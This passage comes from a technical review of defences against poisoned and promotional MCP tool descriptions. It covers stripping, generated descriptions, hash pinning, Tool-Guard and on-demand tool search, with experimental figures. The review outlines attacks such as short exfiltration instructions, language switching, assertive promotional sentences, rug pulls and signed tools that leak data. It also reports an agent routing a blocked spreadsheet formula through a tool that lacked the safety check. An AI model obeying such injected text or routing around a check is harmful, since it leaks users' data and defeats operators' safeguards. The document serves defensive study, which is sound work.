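Attacks can be much shorter than that. The simplest effective one in the experiment is an instruction to read a file and post its contents to an address. It takes fewer than 80 characters, not counting the address, so it could fit within even a 120-character limit. The researchers added it to the end of a description, where truncation might remove it, but an attacker could put it first. Attackers can also switch languages. Chinese fits more meaning into each character than English, and scenarios that combined Chinese or German text with a claim about compliance succeeded in 66.0%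 of runs.

Tightening the length limit on tool descriptions removes useful information from legitimate ones before it stops attacks. An honest developer usually doesn't know where a particular host will cut the text, while an attacker can keep the malicious text short enough to fit. In a rainfall tool's description, for example, a malicious sentence at the start would survive a cut that removed a later rule about missing days.

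### Cutting only the instructions

Wang and colleagues recommend a more selective cut, in which the host scans descriptions and removes suspicious imperative language. But benign descriptions are also full of imperatives, such as "Execute the SQL statement." This is one likely reason that DataSentinel, a prompt-injection detector, flagged 85.5% to 100% of benign tool descriptions in *Subverting Tool Arguments* (2026), depending on the benchmark. An operator who deleted every description it flagged would have few or none left.

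The narrower patterns in Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner flagged only 4.8% of benign descriptions, but they missed more than half of the attacks. Some of the missed attacks put the hostile text outside the description, and others phrased it as a policy statement or used another language. Of the nine benign descriptions that the full scanner flagged, six recommended a related tool, as the rainfall description does with `get_forecast`. Deleting those recommendations would remove some of the most useful guidance on choosing between tools.

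Stripping documentation can also remove safety warnings. In the study of 1,856 MCP tools, 7.0% of tool descriptions and 1.8% of parameter notes contained explicit security guidance, such as access restrictions or advice on preventing misuse. These shares are small, but tools that need such warnings are probably more dangerous than average.

### How much risk would remain?

Shaikh and Montaruli's results by type of attack allow a rough estimate. Of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict, 2,113 ended in a successful attack, and 1,460 of those belong to the class that poisons tool descriptions. Suppose that stripping prevented all 1,460 and changed nothing else. The number of successes left would be

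2,113 − 1,460 = 653

or 7.1% of all runs, compared with 22.9% before. This assumes that attackers keep using the same mix of attacks, including the ones that no longer work. An attacker who used only the remaining classes would succeed in 653 of 3,856 runs, or 16.9%.

But some of the remaining classes also rely on descriptions. The four scenarios that merely mention another mechanism, such as streaming, account for 105 successes in 835 runs. The paper's taxonomy also places the invisible-encoding attack in the description, and its account of the scanner suggests that the parameter-binding attack is there too. Those two attacks add 108 successes in 417 runs.

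| Attacks that stripping prevents | Successes left | Share of all 9,215 runs | Success rate in the remaining classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description-poisoning class | 653 | 7.1% | 16.9% |
| Also the four that mention another mechanism | 548 | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| Also parameter binding and invisible encoding | 440 | 4.8% | 16.9% |

With these corrections, stripping looks better against attackers who do not adapt, and about the same against those who do. Some of the last 440 successes may also depend partly on descriptions, so 4.8% could still be too high. The parameter-binding attack could also still work in a different form, since a parameter name alone influenced a call in Kosman's trial.

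An attacker can also concentrate on the most effective of the remaining classes instead of spreading attempts evenly. Confused-deputy attacks, which arrive through tool results, succeeded nearly as often as description poisoning, so an attacker who can get text into those results would lose almost nothing by switching to them. Removing the prose helps far more against an attacker who can publish a tool but cannot get the agent to call it.

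### Promotional wording

Stripping also counters selection manipulation, wording that makes a model prefer one tool over its rivals without an openly malicious instruction. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*. They gave models a request and two tools that were identical except that one had an edited description. They ran each request twice, swapping the tools' order, and counted how often the model called each tool correctly.

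The most effective single edit was to add a sentence saying that the tool is "the most effective function for this purpose" and "should be called whenever possible". GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of about 7.5 to 1. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the ratio was 7.8 to 1. Combining this sentence with a longer description, a usage example and claims about popularity and maintenance raised the ratios to 12.2 and 11.2.

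They then tested ten models on a larger set of requests. Each cell below gives the percentage of cases in which the model correctly used the edited tool, followed by the percentage for the original. A model could use both tools in the same case, so the two percentages can add up to more than 100.

| Model | "Most effective" sentence | "Actively maintained" | "Trusted by OpenAI" | Usage example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
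| GPT-4.1 | 87.5 / 10.6 | 87.7 / 20.6 | 61.6 / 48.0 | 50.4 / 40.6 |
| o4-mini | 87.2 / 0.0 | 83.8 / 1.7 | 76.0 / 8.8 | 50.5 / 33.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.5 / 4.4 | 68.5 / 19.2 | 45.4 / 42.6 | 57.3 / 29.5 |
| ToolACE-2-8B | 65.1 / 18.9 | 41.3 / 40.5 | 41.4 / 41.6 | 50.0 / 29.0 |
| Average of all ten | 81.8 / 7.3 | 61.8 / 30.5 | 55.1 / 39.4 | 53.2 / 31.5 |

The assertive sentence worked on every model, while the effects of the other edits varied much more by model. o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, was the most sensitive to the assertive sentence and strongly preferred tools described as trusted by OpenAI. That description had no effect on ToolACE-2-8B, a small open model. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may respond differently.

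This kind of manipulation is hard to detect from task success rates. GPT-4.1 answered about 80% of requests correctly whichever tool it preferred. The user gets the right answer, but the data and the payment may go to a different company. A length limit doesn't solve the problem, because the assertive sentence is only 92 characters long.

Even without descriptions, an agent's choice between equivalent tools can depend on the order in which they are listed. When both tools had the same description, GPT-4.1 used the first one listed in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B never correctly used the second. An operator who strips descriptions should therefore also have the host shuffle the tool order.

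### Do names matter more without descriptions?

Attackers can put promotional wording in names as well. In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) had a language model repeatedly rewrite a tool's name and description to attract more calls. The tool competed with four others that could do the same job, so an even split would give it 20% of the calls. As a defence, the agent's own model rewrote all the descriptions in neutral language but left the names alone. The table shows how often agents chose the promoted tool before and after this defence. For comparison, the researchers tested a fixed promotional text added only to the description.

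| Model | Fixed text in the description (%) | Optimised name and description (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 68.6 → 30.2 | 81.6 → 48.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 56.1 → 21.3 | 48.6 → 30.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.4 → 37.5 | 73.6 → 63.3 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 89.4 → 22.7 | 50.7 → 32.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1 → 20.4 | 33.9 → 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.2 → 32.7 | 45.9 → 34.3 |

On average, neutral rewriting removed about four fifths of the advantage from the fixed text, but less than half of the advantage from the optimised names and descriptions. The names probably explain some of this difference, but perhaps not all of it, because the attacking model had instructions to present its promotion as fact, and a neutral rewrite may keep claims worded as fact. Deleting the descriptions would separate the two explanations, but Sneh and colleagues did not test that. When they let the attacker optimise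 against the defence, the rate for DeepSeek rose from 48.6% to 59.7%.

Other experiments suggest that names matter more when descriptions contain less information. *Live API-Bench* (2025) replaced the names of functions and their arguments with meaningless ones. Performance fell by only 3% on a set of tools with detailed descriptions, but it fell to nearly zero on two sets of more generic tools.

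*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on ten groups of five interchangeable services by scrambling different parts of their text. When the descriptions were left readable, scrambling the names changed models' choices less, and less consistently, than scrambling the descriptions did. Scrambling both the descriptions and the parameter notes shifted about 45% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices to different services, and scrambling the names as well shifted more, so names still had some influence once the descriptions were useless. Even with all the text scrambled, the models did not choose evenly among the services.

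Some of that preference may come from training. After Blankenstein and colleagues further trained a small Qwen model on text about one language-detection service, that service's share of the model's calls rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. If a model given only a bare schema chooses tools by names familiar from training, an attacker could benefit by imitating a popular service. No one seems to have measured how well this works without descriptions.

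Blankenstein and colleagues also propose a way to limit selection manipulation without deleting anything. A smaller model lists the tools that can handle the request, and the software picks one at random. Promotional wording can still get a tool onto the list, but the tool then gets no more than an equal share of the calls. In their test, 99.6% of the listed tools were suitable, but the model left out 11% of the suitable ones.

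To stop attacks through names, the host has to replace the server's names with its own. Meaningless replacements would be safe but could make the tools unusable, as Live API-Bench found. A name the operator chooses, such as `get_past_daily_rainfall`, keeps the most important information, but to choose it the operator has to read the tool's documentation and decide what the model needs to know.

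## Can the prose be kept if someone trustworthy writes or checks it?

A tool description is risky mainly because a stranger wrote it, so operators can often keep the prose if a trusted person or program writes or checks it. In the most direct test, a program wrote new descriptions from the tools' source code, and agents completed slightly more tasks with these than with the originals. Operators can also write descriptions themselves, approve a description and block later changes to it, or check each call before it runs. Replacing or freezing the text does not protect against a tool whose code is malicious.

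### Descriptions generated from code

Rewording a tool's description is not enough if the description is inaccurate. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare 19,200 descriptions from 2,214 servers with the code behind them, and found mismatches in 9.93%. The most common problem was a description that overstated what the code did. Other descriptions left out side effects. In an illustrative case, a weather tool also saves each city the user asks about and reports the query to an analytics service. Many mismatches arise innocently, for example when the code changes after the developer writes the description.

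Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTDESC*, avoid the developer's description altogether. Their program works in four steps.

1. **Extract the code that the tool runs.** The program finds the function that handles a call and follows every function it calls in turn. A language model then removes branches that the tool can never reach. One tool for finding research papers, for example, uses shared code that can filter by year, but it never passes a year to that code. The filter therefore doesn't belong in its description.
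2. **Remove text that could mislead the writer.** The program deletes all comments and docstrings, cuts function and variable names to 20 characters, and has a model take promotional words such as "best" out of the names.
3. **Write the description.** A model produces a summary, a list of functions and an input schema from the remaining code.
4. **Test the claims.** A model turns each claim that can be tested into a small task, and an agent attempts it with the real tool. Another model reads the log and decides whether the claim was true. The program corrects or deletes false claims, and drops those it can't test.

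The last step matters because models misread code. The `apply_formula` tool, for example, writes a formula into a spreadsheet cell and rejects any formula that doesn't begin with "=". The first draft of its description stated that the tool adds a missing "=". The agent got an error when it tried a formula without one, and the final description stated that the "=" is required.

`apply_formula` also blocks certain unsafe formulas, but the developer's description didn't mention this. With that description, the agent tried a blocked formula, got an error, and then wrote the same formula into the sheet with a general data-writing tool that lacks this check. With the generated description, the agent declined before making any tool calls.

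### How well do generated descriptions work?

Ye and colleagues tested 52 tools from 12 public servers. For each tool, a model wrote four tasks, two based on the original description and two on the generated one. An agent running Gemini 3 Flash then attempted all 208 tasks with each version of the description.

| Description | Tasks completed, of 208 | Task success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 175 | 84.1% |
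| Generated, without the list of functions | 179.5 | 86.3% |
| Generated, full | 182.5 | 87.7% |

The last two rows include half tasks because they are averages over the four models that generated the descriptions. The gain is small, and the test favours the generated text, since half of the tasks were based on it and may involve features that the original never mentioned. The results are better evidence that replacing the text did no harm than that it helped, because at most two tasks succeeded only with the original, whichever model wrote the descriptions.

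Only 16 of the 52 tools had complete and detailed original descriptions, and seven had no parameter notes, so the originals were not hard to match. Generated descriptions might not do as well against thorough documentation like ToolTalk's.

With Gemini 3 Flash, the cheapest of the commercial models, a description cost $0.013 and took about 26 seconds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost $0.106 per tool, and its full descriptions gave the highest success rate, 89.9%. The operator pays this once for each version of a tool. The full descriptions raised the cost of running the agent by only 0.3% on average.

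### Attacks on the generator

Ye and colleagues also ran the program on seven published attacks, five with open instructions and two with promotional wording. They read the new descriptions and found none of the hostile or promotional text, but they did not run an agent on them. This is unsurprising because developers often write a tool's description as a docstring, and the program deletes docstrings.

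An attacker who knows about the program can still try to influence it through names in the code. To test this, the researchers had a model rename functions and variables in 12 tools, using flattering words, over 15 rounds. In each round, the agent chose between the original tool and the renamed copy, both with generated descriptions. The agent chose the copy between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time.

These figures measure manipulation of the agent's choice between two tools that do the same thing, not attack success in the usual sense. Chance would produce 50%, and 67.4% means the agent preferred the copy by about two to one. In the experiment by Faghih and colleagues, one assertive sentence in an ordinary description made GPT-4.1 prefer that tool by more than seven to one.

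The rate showed no upward trend over the 15 rounds (p = 0.87), which Ye and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. But an attacker can keep the names from the best round, so steady improvement isn't necessary. It is unclear how much those names helped. If each round used all four tasks for each tool, it had about 48 choices, and the standard error would be about seven points. The best of 15 such rounds would look good even if the names had no effect.

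In another test, the agent chose between a tool and a deliberately worse copy, again with generated descriptions for both. It picked the copy 18.8% of the time when one feature was disabled, but 41.6% of the time when the security checks were removed. Generated descriptions therefore seem to convey missing features much better than missing safeguards.

The program's main limit is that it needs the source code. The present version reads only Python and TypeScript, and the code of a remote server isn't available. Ye and colleagues drew 20 servers at random and had to drop eight that were remote or needed a paid account. They also assume that the code isn't malicious and leave detecting malicious code to malware scanners.

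### Descriptions that the operator supplies

For a remote server, the operator can write the description from the provider's public documentation and a few trial calls. The host keeps these descriptions in a file. When a server lists its tools, the host discards the server's text and gives the model the operator's version. The server still receives calls in the usual form, so it needs no changes.

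An operator could read the developer's description of the rainfall tool from the first section and copy all four sentences into the file unchanged. The model would lose no information, and the server's developer could no longer change what the model reads about the tool.

For this to work, the file has to replace everything in the definition that can hold free text, not only the tool description. The host should also hide any tool that has no entry in the file, or a server could get new text to the model by adding a tool. Each entry should identify its server by web address or launch command, because two servers can report the same name. As with a bare schema, attacks through tool results and error messages remain possible.

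There seems to be no published test of operator-written descriptions against attacks. They should affect task success much as other good descriptions do, such as the enriched ones Hasan and colleagues tested. Writing them is a reasonable amount of work for ten tools but too much for several hundred.

### Training a model to rewrite descriptions

Having a model write the new text can reduce the work. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* trains a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to do this. Each training example pairs a poor description with a good one. At first, many examples also include a summary of what happened when an agent used the tool. These summaries become rarer as training goes on, so the model learns to write a good description without them. For a new tool, it needs only the existing description and schema.

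The researchers trained the model on 991 tools and tested it on tools outside that set. The table shows the percentage of requests for which GPT-4.1 got every step right. For the middle column, a general-purpose model rewrote the text following fixed guidelines.

| Requests | Original | Rewritten from guidelines | Rewritten by the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench services, several steps | 33.5 | 41.5 | 44.6 |
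| ToolBench services, one step | 59.2 | 61.6 | 60.7 |
| Film database | 49.5 | 58.0 | 74.9 |
| Spotify | 34.9 | 45.7 | 49.3 |

On one-step requests, an ordinary model with good guidelines did just as well. The trained model had a clear advantage on multi-step requests to the film database and a smaller one on other multi-step requests. These tests were somewhat artificial, because the software made the correct call at each step even if the agent had chosen the wrong one. In a more realistic test, the agent's own calls ran and it had up to 150 extra tools to choose from. In that test, the rewritten descriptions raised the success rate by an average of 61% relative to the originals.

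The rewriter can also add facts that nobody has checked. The original description of a service that rates how walkable a place is was just "Get Walk Score", and one parameter note came from an unrelated film service. The trained model added limits for latitude and longitude and the exact values that other parameters accept, all inferred from the schema. The researchers acknowledge that the model may sometimes add constraints that the server doesn't enforce, and they have not measured how often. An operator could catch some of these errors by testing the claims on the real tool, as TRUSTDESC does.

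This method improves descriptions, but it does not defend against injection. The rewriter reads the original text, so a hostile instruction could carry over into the new version or affect the rewriter itself. When Sneh and colleagues had models reword promotional descriptions in neutral language, the promoted tools kept part of their advantage. A program that works from code without comments is safer in this respect because it never reads the developer's claims.

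### Pinning approved text

Even if an operator reads a tool's description and finds it harmless, the provider can change it later. *ETDI* (2025) uses the term *rug pull* for a malicious change that a provider makes to a tool after the user has approved it. The usual countermeasure is *pinning*, in which the host stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of the tool's definition when the operator approves the tool. The host recomputes the hash whenever the server lists its tools and, if it has changed, blocks the tool until the operator approves the new version.

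The hash has to cover more than the description. *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal project by the developer jkelly-dev1, tested several ways of computing the hash against eight harmful changes to tool definitions. Hashing only the name and description caught one or two, while hashing the whole definition caught up to seven. The remaining change was in an outside document that the schema referred to, so the definition itself stayed the same.

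Schema changes can also give an agent new powers. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) describes an update to Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer. The update added a `shell` parameter to the `execute_command` tool, which lets the agent choose the program that interprets the command. All the old calls still worked, so the update would have passed a compatibility check.

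Pinning creates a lot of work because honest developers change their tools often. Ameur and colleagues examined 604 releases of 39 servers from January 2025 to September 2026 and counted how often each rule would have required an existing tool to be approved again.

| Rule for asking again | Requests for approval |
|---|---|
| Any change to the definition | 2,004 |
| Any change to the input schema | 1,197 |
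| Only schema changes that might let the agent do more | 645 |

Official reference servers caused only 109 of the 2,004 requests. The popular third-party servers caused the rest, about eight per update. Requiring approval for each new tool would add another 907 requests to every row. Ameur and colleagues warn that even 645 requests in 21 months may lead people to approve changes without reading them.

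The lower counts come from ignoring changes to descriptions. In 807 cases, only the description or title had changed, and those changes could introduce tool poisoning. An operator who relies on the server's text therefore has to accept the highest count. Supplying the descriptions and using a rule that checks only the schema works better than doing either alone. The server's new text never reaches the model, so the rule can safely ignore changes to it, at least as far as injection is concerned.

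Few products offer any of this by default. Ameur and colleagues looked at eight MCP products in September 2026. They could determine the behaviour of six, and none of those prompted for fresh approval when a tool's schema was expanded to allow more. One had an optional check that reports changes. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) found that 32 of 41 hosts have no approval step for ordinary tool calls in their default setup. On many hosts, the operator would have to build the re-approval step as well as the hash.

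A matching hash proves only that the definition has not changed. If the description was already poisoned when the operator approved it, pinning keeps the poisoned version. A hash of the definition also does not cover the tool's code. In the rug pull that *ETDI* uses as an example, an approved wallpaper tool starts to search the user's documents for financial terms and upload what it finds. The provider could make that change without altering the description.

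Checking the publisher's signature doesn't solve this problem either. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a correctly signed tool for reading scanned documents. The tool kept data from earlier calls and hid it in later requests to a destination it had permission to use. A recent defence from Meta blocked direct transfers to other addresses, but this leak succeeded in every trial.

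### Limiting what a poisoned description can do

Some defences keep the server's text and try to limit its influence. Tool-Guard (Shi et al., ICML 2026) is designed to stop attacks in which one tool's description makes the agent misuse another tool.

Suppose a user asks for an account balance, and the balance tool's description includes a false requirement that the agent first transfer $100 to a certain account. The agent proposes the transfer. Before the call runs, Tool-Guard has a model check whether the tool fits the user's request and whether the values in the call come from the user or from earlier results. The transfer fails both checks, because the user never asked for one and the account number came from neither the user nor an earlier result.

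Tool-Guard then moves the transfer tool to a separate list and has the agent plan again, once for each list, so neither new plan combines the poisoned description with access to the transfer tool. Both tools remain available, so the agent can still make a transfer if the user wants one.

Shi and colleagues tested this on the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, using the kind of attack that five existing defences had reduced but not stopped. Each cell shows the percentage without Tool-Guard, then the percentage with it.

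| Model | Attack success | Task success, no attack | Task success, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.3 → 2.1 | 76.3 → 72.2 | 54.6 → 58.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 → 1.0 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 59.8 → 58.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.0 → 1.0 | 69.1 → 78.4 | 57.7 → 50.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6 → 0.0 | 60.8 → 62.9 | 27.8 → 37.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.1 → 1.0 | 69.1 → 69.1 | 72.2 → 67.0 |

Tool-Guard stopped nearly all the attacks on every model. Its effect on task success is less clear. When there was no attack, GPT-4o completed four fewer tasks with Tool-Guard than without it, but repeated runs of the defended agent also varied by about four points. Some failures occurred because the check mistook legitimate requests for attacks, including a request to find and delete the largest file in a drive.

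The check accounted for most of the security benefit. When the researchers kept it but removed the separate lists, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded no more often, but its task success when not under attack fell to 55.7%. The lists matter because they give the agent a way to continue after a rejected call.

An agent with Tool-Guard used about 1.5 times as many tokens as an unprotected one and took 3.7 times as long to complete tasks. The defence held up fairly well against attackers who adapted to it. On GPT-4o-mini, attack text automatically optimised against the defence succeeded in 2.1% of cases, compared with 15.5% without Tool-Guard. All five models tested are from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may benefit less because many already resist such attacks.

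The prompts in the paper's appendix show weaker separation than the main text describes. The planning prompt puts both lists in a single request and tells the model to choose from only one, so the poisoned text is still in the model's input. The main text also states that the checks never receive poisoned descriptions, but the prompt for judging whether a tool fits the request includes that tool's description. This makes little difference when the attacker has poisoned some other tool, but if the attacker wrote the description of the tool under review, the checking model reads the attacker's text.

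An operator can't simply combine such a check with a bare schema, because the check compares the user's request with the tool's stated purpose. Without a description, it has only the tool's name to compare. `send_money` would probably be clear enough, but `sync_records` could mean a harmless refresh or an upload to another company. The check's prompt tells the model to accept a tool unless it is completely unrelated to the task, so a vague name would usually pass. A one-line purpose written by the operator would give the check something reliable to compare with the request.

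## Can documentation be held back until the agent needs it?

With *on-demand loading*, the model starts with a search function or a short list of tool names, and receives a tool's full documentation only after it searches for or chooses that tool. This removes most of the tokens that tool definitions take up. Agents usually complete about as many tasks as when all documentation is loaded at the start, and sometimes more if they perform poorly with long tool lists. The main weakness is that a search can miss a tool the task needs. On-demand loading also keeps many poisoned descriptions out of unrelated tasks, but an attacker can write a description that the search is likely to find.

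### What the model sees first

| Form | At the start, the model sees | What brings in the full text |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval by the host | The full text of a few tools | The host picks the tools whose text best matches the request |
| Tool search | A search tool and perhaps a few common tools | The model writes a search |
| Two-stage selection | The name and a short description of every tool | The model picks a tool, then fills in its parameters |
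| Skill files | The name and a short description of each file | The model opens a file |

With retrieval by the host, the model has no part in the choice and may not know that other tools exist. With tool search, it can try again if the first results look wrong. Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the documentation for the company's current models, describes these steps:

1. The operator's software sends every tool definition with each request and marks the ones to defer.
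2. The model sees the search tool and any tools that the operator did not defer. Anthropic suggests keeping the three to five most used tools loaded.
3. When the model needs something else, it writes a search, either as a text pattern or in ordinary words.
4. Anthropic's servers compare the search with each tool's name, description, parameter names and parameter notes. They return up to five matches by default.
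5. The servers add the full definitions of those matches to the conversation, and the model calls the one it wants.

To answer a question about last month's rain in Leeds, the model might search for "rainfall" and receive the full definition of `get_rainfall`, including the 31-day limit and the rule about missing days. None of that text would take up space in the model's context before the search.

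OpenAI's *Tool search* describes a similar feature, but what the model sees at the start depends on what the operator defers. If the operator defers a single function, the model still sees its name and description, and only the parameters load later. If the operator defers a whole MCP server or a named group of functions, the model sees only the name and description of the server or group. Deferring functions one by one therefore does not keep suspicious function descriptions out of the context.

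An agent can also read documentation one level at a time. *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations* (2026) gives an agent a tool for browsing the manual of a physics simulator. In one example, the agent was looking for a velocity command and picked `ball property` from a list of names. That command's documentation covered something else, so the agent went back to the list. The wrong guess only led to some extra reading, whereas with a bare schema it could have led to a wrong call.

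### Does accuracy change?

Anthropic and OpenAI both report that tool search saves tokens, but only Anthropic reports a gain in accuracy. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a set-up with more than 50 tools, in which tool search cut the tokens used before the agent began work from about 77,000 to 8,700. In the company's internal tests on large tool collections, accuracy rose for both models it names, but the company does not give the number of tasks. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used 47% fewer tokens with tool search on 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers, and was equally accurate. The Next Web (2026) reported the same saving in March.

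*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing or by calling tools from a set of 158. The host normally shows the agent only the tools relevant to the application in use, but an extra test gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158.

In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) gave three open models 119 tasks in a simulated business with 42 tools. The agent saw either all 42 definitions or only the two or three that a small selection model had picked. In *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026), who work for the company Arcade, compared a fixed list of 100 tools with Arcade's search interface over the same tools.

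| Test and model | Tools | Success with all tools shown (%) | Success with on-demand loading (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4 | Not stated | 49.0 | 74.0 |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 | Not stated | 79.5 | 88.1 |
| Jia and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 158 | 15.5 | 20.5 |
| Rai, Nemotron 3 Nano | 42 | 36.1 | 56.3 |
| Rai, Gemma 4 26B | 42 | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| Rai, Qwen3.8 27B | 42 | 85.7 | 82.4 |
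| Partee and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 | 83.5 | 84.4 |
| Partee and colleagues, Sonnet 5 | 100 | 93.8 | 91.4 |

Models that did badly with the full list gained the most from on-demand loading. In the last four rows, where the agent already completed most of its tasks, on-demand loading raised or lowered the number of completed tasks by at most four. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude chooses tools less accurately once it has more than 30 to 50. Sonnet 5 still completed 76 of 81 runs with 100 tools in view, so the limit for newer models may be higher, or may depend on how similar the tools are.

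The OSWorld-MCP result needs some caution because Gemini had at most 15 steps per task and some of the five-point difference could be noise. The difference amounts to about 18 of 361 tasks, all among the 250 in which a tool could save effort. Accuracy on those tasks fell from 24.9% to 18.0% with the full list. The model also used tools less often, which Jia and colleagues attribute to the length of the descriptions. But shuffling the order of the retrieved tools raised overall accuracy from 20.5% to 22.7%, and that gain came entirely from tasks for which no tool was especially useful.

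### Does it save money?

Token savings don't necessarily lower the bill, because each search adds a turn in which the client resends the conversation. In tests by Partee and colleagues, workflows with one search used a median of 28% less input than with the fixed list, while those with three searches used 32% more. The total bill fell by 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna, which could be due to chance, and by 21.8% for Sonnet 5. In the Sonnet runs, the search interface also kept long tool results out of the conversation, so not all of the saving came from deferring definitions.

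For short lookups with 8 to 37 tools, searching for tools increased input by 22%. Partee and colleagues estimate that a fixed list is cheaper below about 25 to 28 tools. Anthropic suggests considering tool search with ten or more tools, but recommends loading all tools upfront when every request uses every tool.

### Choosing first and filling in parameters later

In *Efficient On-Device Agents via Adaptive Context Management*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2025) built a two-stage design for phones, which have little memory. The agent runs on xLAM-2 3B, a small model they trained further for this purpose. Its context starts with the name and a short description of every tool. Once the model selects a tool, the software adds that tool's full schema, and the model writes the call. This reduced the initial tool text from 2,120 tokens to 347.

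The scores measure whether the agent avoided unnecessary tools (precision) and called all the required ones (recall), not whether it finished the task. Each cell gives the score with every schema loaded, then the score with two-stage selection.

| Type of task | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Passing work to a cloud agent | 1.00 → 0.97 | 1.00 → 0.95 |
| Using several tools on the phone | 0.79 → 0.92 | 0.92 → 0.88 |
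| Combining the phone and the cloud | 0.94 → 0.85 | 0.87 → 0.74 |

Recall fell in all three rows. If the model picks the wrong tool in the first stage, it doesn't have the schema of the right one, and Vijayvargiya and Lokesh note that this makes the mistake harder to correct. The loss disappeared when they also replaced the conversation history with short running notes. But on ToolAlpaca, an outside benchmark whose tools have more parameters, adding two-stage selection to the running notes lowered recall from 0.72 to 0.58. A larger model might recover from a wrong first choice more easily, but this experiment tested only small ones.

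Two-stage selection delays the types and parameter notes but keeps a description of every tool in the context from the start. A security-minded operator would want to withhold the descriptions instead.

### When the search misses a tool

An agent can't call a tool that its search never returns. Partee and colleagues tested their search on ToolRet, a public benchmark with 7,961 queries and 44,453 tools. Their search placed every tool a query needed among the top ten results for 45.2% of queries, compared with 28.8% for BM25, a standard keyword-ranking method. They also cite a benchmark of 527 tools on live servers in which retrieval errors caused nearly half of all failures.

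Tasks with several steps are difficult because the user's request often doesn't mention every step. To edit an issue in a project tracker, for example, an agent may first need another tool to look up the issue's identifier. An agent that searches for "edit issue" may receive the editing tool without the lookup tool. Of 1,181 tools that Arcade maintains, 504 need an identifier that only an earlier call can supply.

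The search did much better in the 100-tool workflows, where the agent's first search returned everything it needed in 304 of 327 sessions. Partee and colleagues attribute only one of the 24 missing tools to the ranking, and most of them to how the agent had divided up the task.

On-demand loading therefore makes it more valuable for one tool's documentation to mention related tools. A model with the full list in its context can notice `get_forecast` without help, but if only `get_rainfall` has loaded, the sentence in its documentation recommending `get_forecast` for predictions may be the model's only sign that that tool exists.

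Larger collections make a miss more likely. In Rai's experiments, the first stage of the selection system found the necessary tools 65% of the time with 200 tools and 44% of the time with 2,000. The outcome then depended on what the agent could do after a miss. With 2,000 tools, an agent that could request more tools without limit completed four of ten tasks and took an average of 223 seconds per task. An agent that first searched the full collection again, and could then make at most two requests for more tools, completed nine and averaged 16 seconds. A simpler agent that did all its own searching also completed nine and averaged six seconds. Ten tasks are too few for precise rates, but an agent given all 2,000 definitions at once completed none, because they did not fit in the context window.

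The text that finally loads also has to be complete. In part of Rai's study, the agent searched for tools, received a short code outline of each one, and wrote a script that called them. Rai compared outlines with and without notes on what each tool returns:

| Model | Success without notes on results (%) | Success with notes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 97.5 | 99.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 66.4 | 89.1 |
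| Nemotron 3 Nano | 16.0 | 55.5 |

These losses are much larger than most of those in the earlier experiments on missing descriptions, probably because an agent writing a script has to know the form of one tool's result in advance to pass it to the next tool. An agent that makes one call at a time can look at the result first. Rai wrote the notes by hand for a simulated set of tools, so real documentation may help less.

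### Which poisoned descriptions reach the model?

A poisoned description can't influence a model that never receives it. With tool search, for example, a request to send an email would probably not load the poisoned addition tool from Invariant Labs' demonstration, so the attack would fail.

Let q be the share of tasks in which the poisoned tool loads, and a the attack success rate once it has loaded. The attack success rate across all tasks is then q × a. If a is 25% and the tool loads in 4% of tasks, the overall rate is 1%. Over ten independent tasks, the chance of at least one successful attack is

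1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10

compared with 0.94 when the description is always present. The benefit depends on q staying small, which an attacker can influence, and on a staying the same, which is also doubtful.

In a small test with Qwen3.8 27B, Rai compared how often attacks in tool results succeeded under different ways of loading tools. The attacks succeeded in 14.8% of 108 runs when the agent saw every tool and in 9.3% when it searched for tools and wrote scripts, a difference that could be due to chance. None succeeded when a selection model first chose about two tools for the agent. Rai attributes this mainly to the agent having no access to the tools the attacker wanted it to misuse, as with the tool filters described earlier.

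This test is weak evidence about withholding text because it covered only six tasks, mixed on-demand loading with script writing, and included no poisoned descriptions. An agent that can search for more tools is less restricted than one behind a fixed filter, because a tool result could contain malicious instructions to search for the missing tool and call it.

### Writing a description to be found

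Search systems rank tools using text that an attacker may have written. Anthropic's search uses descriptions and parameter notes, and Anthropic advises developers to add keywords that match how users describe their tasks, which the developer of a hostile server can also do. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes a company gateway whose index also includes the server's description of itself.

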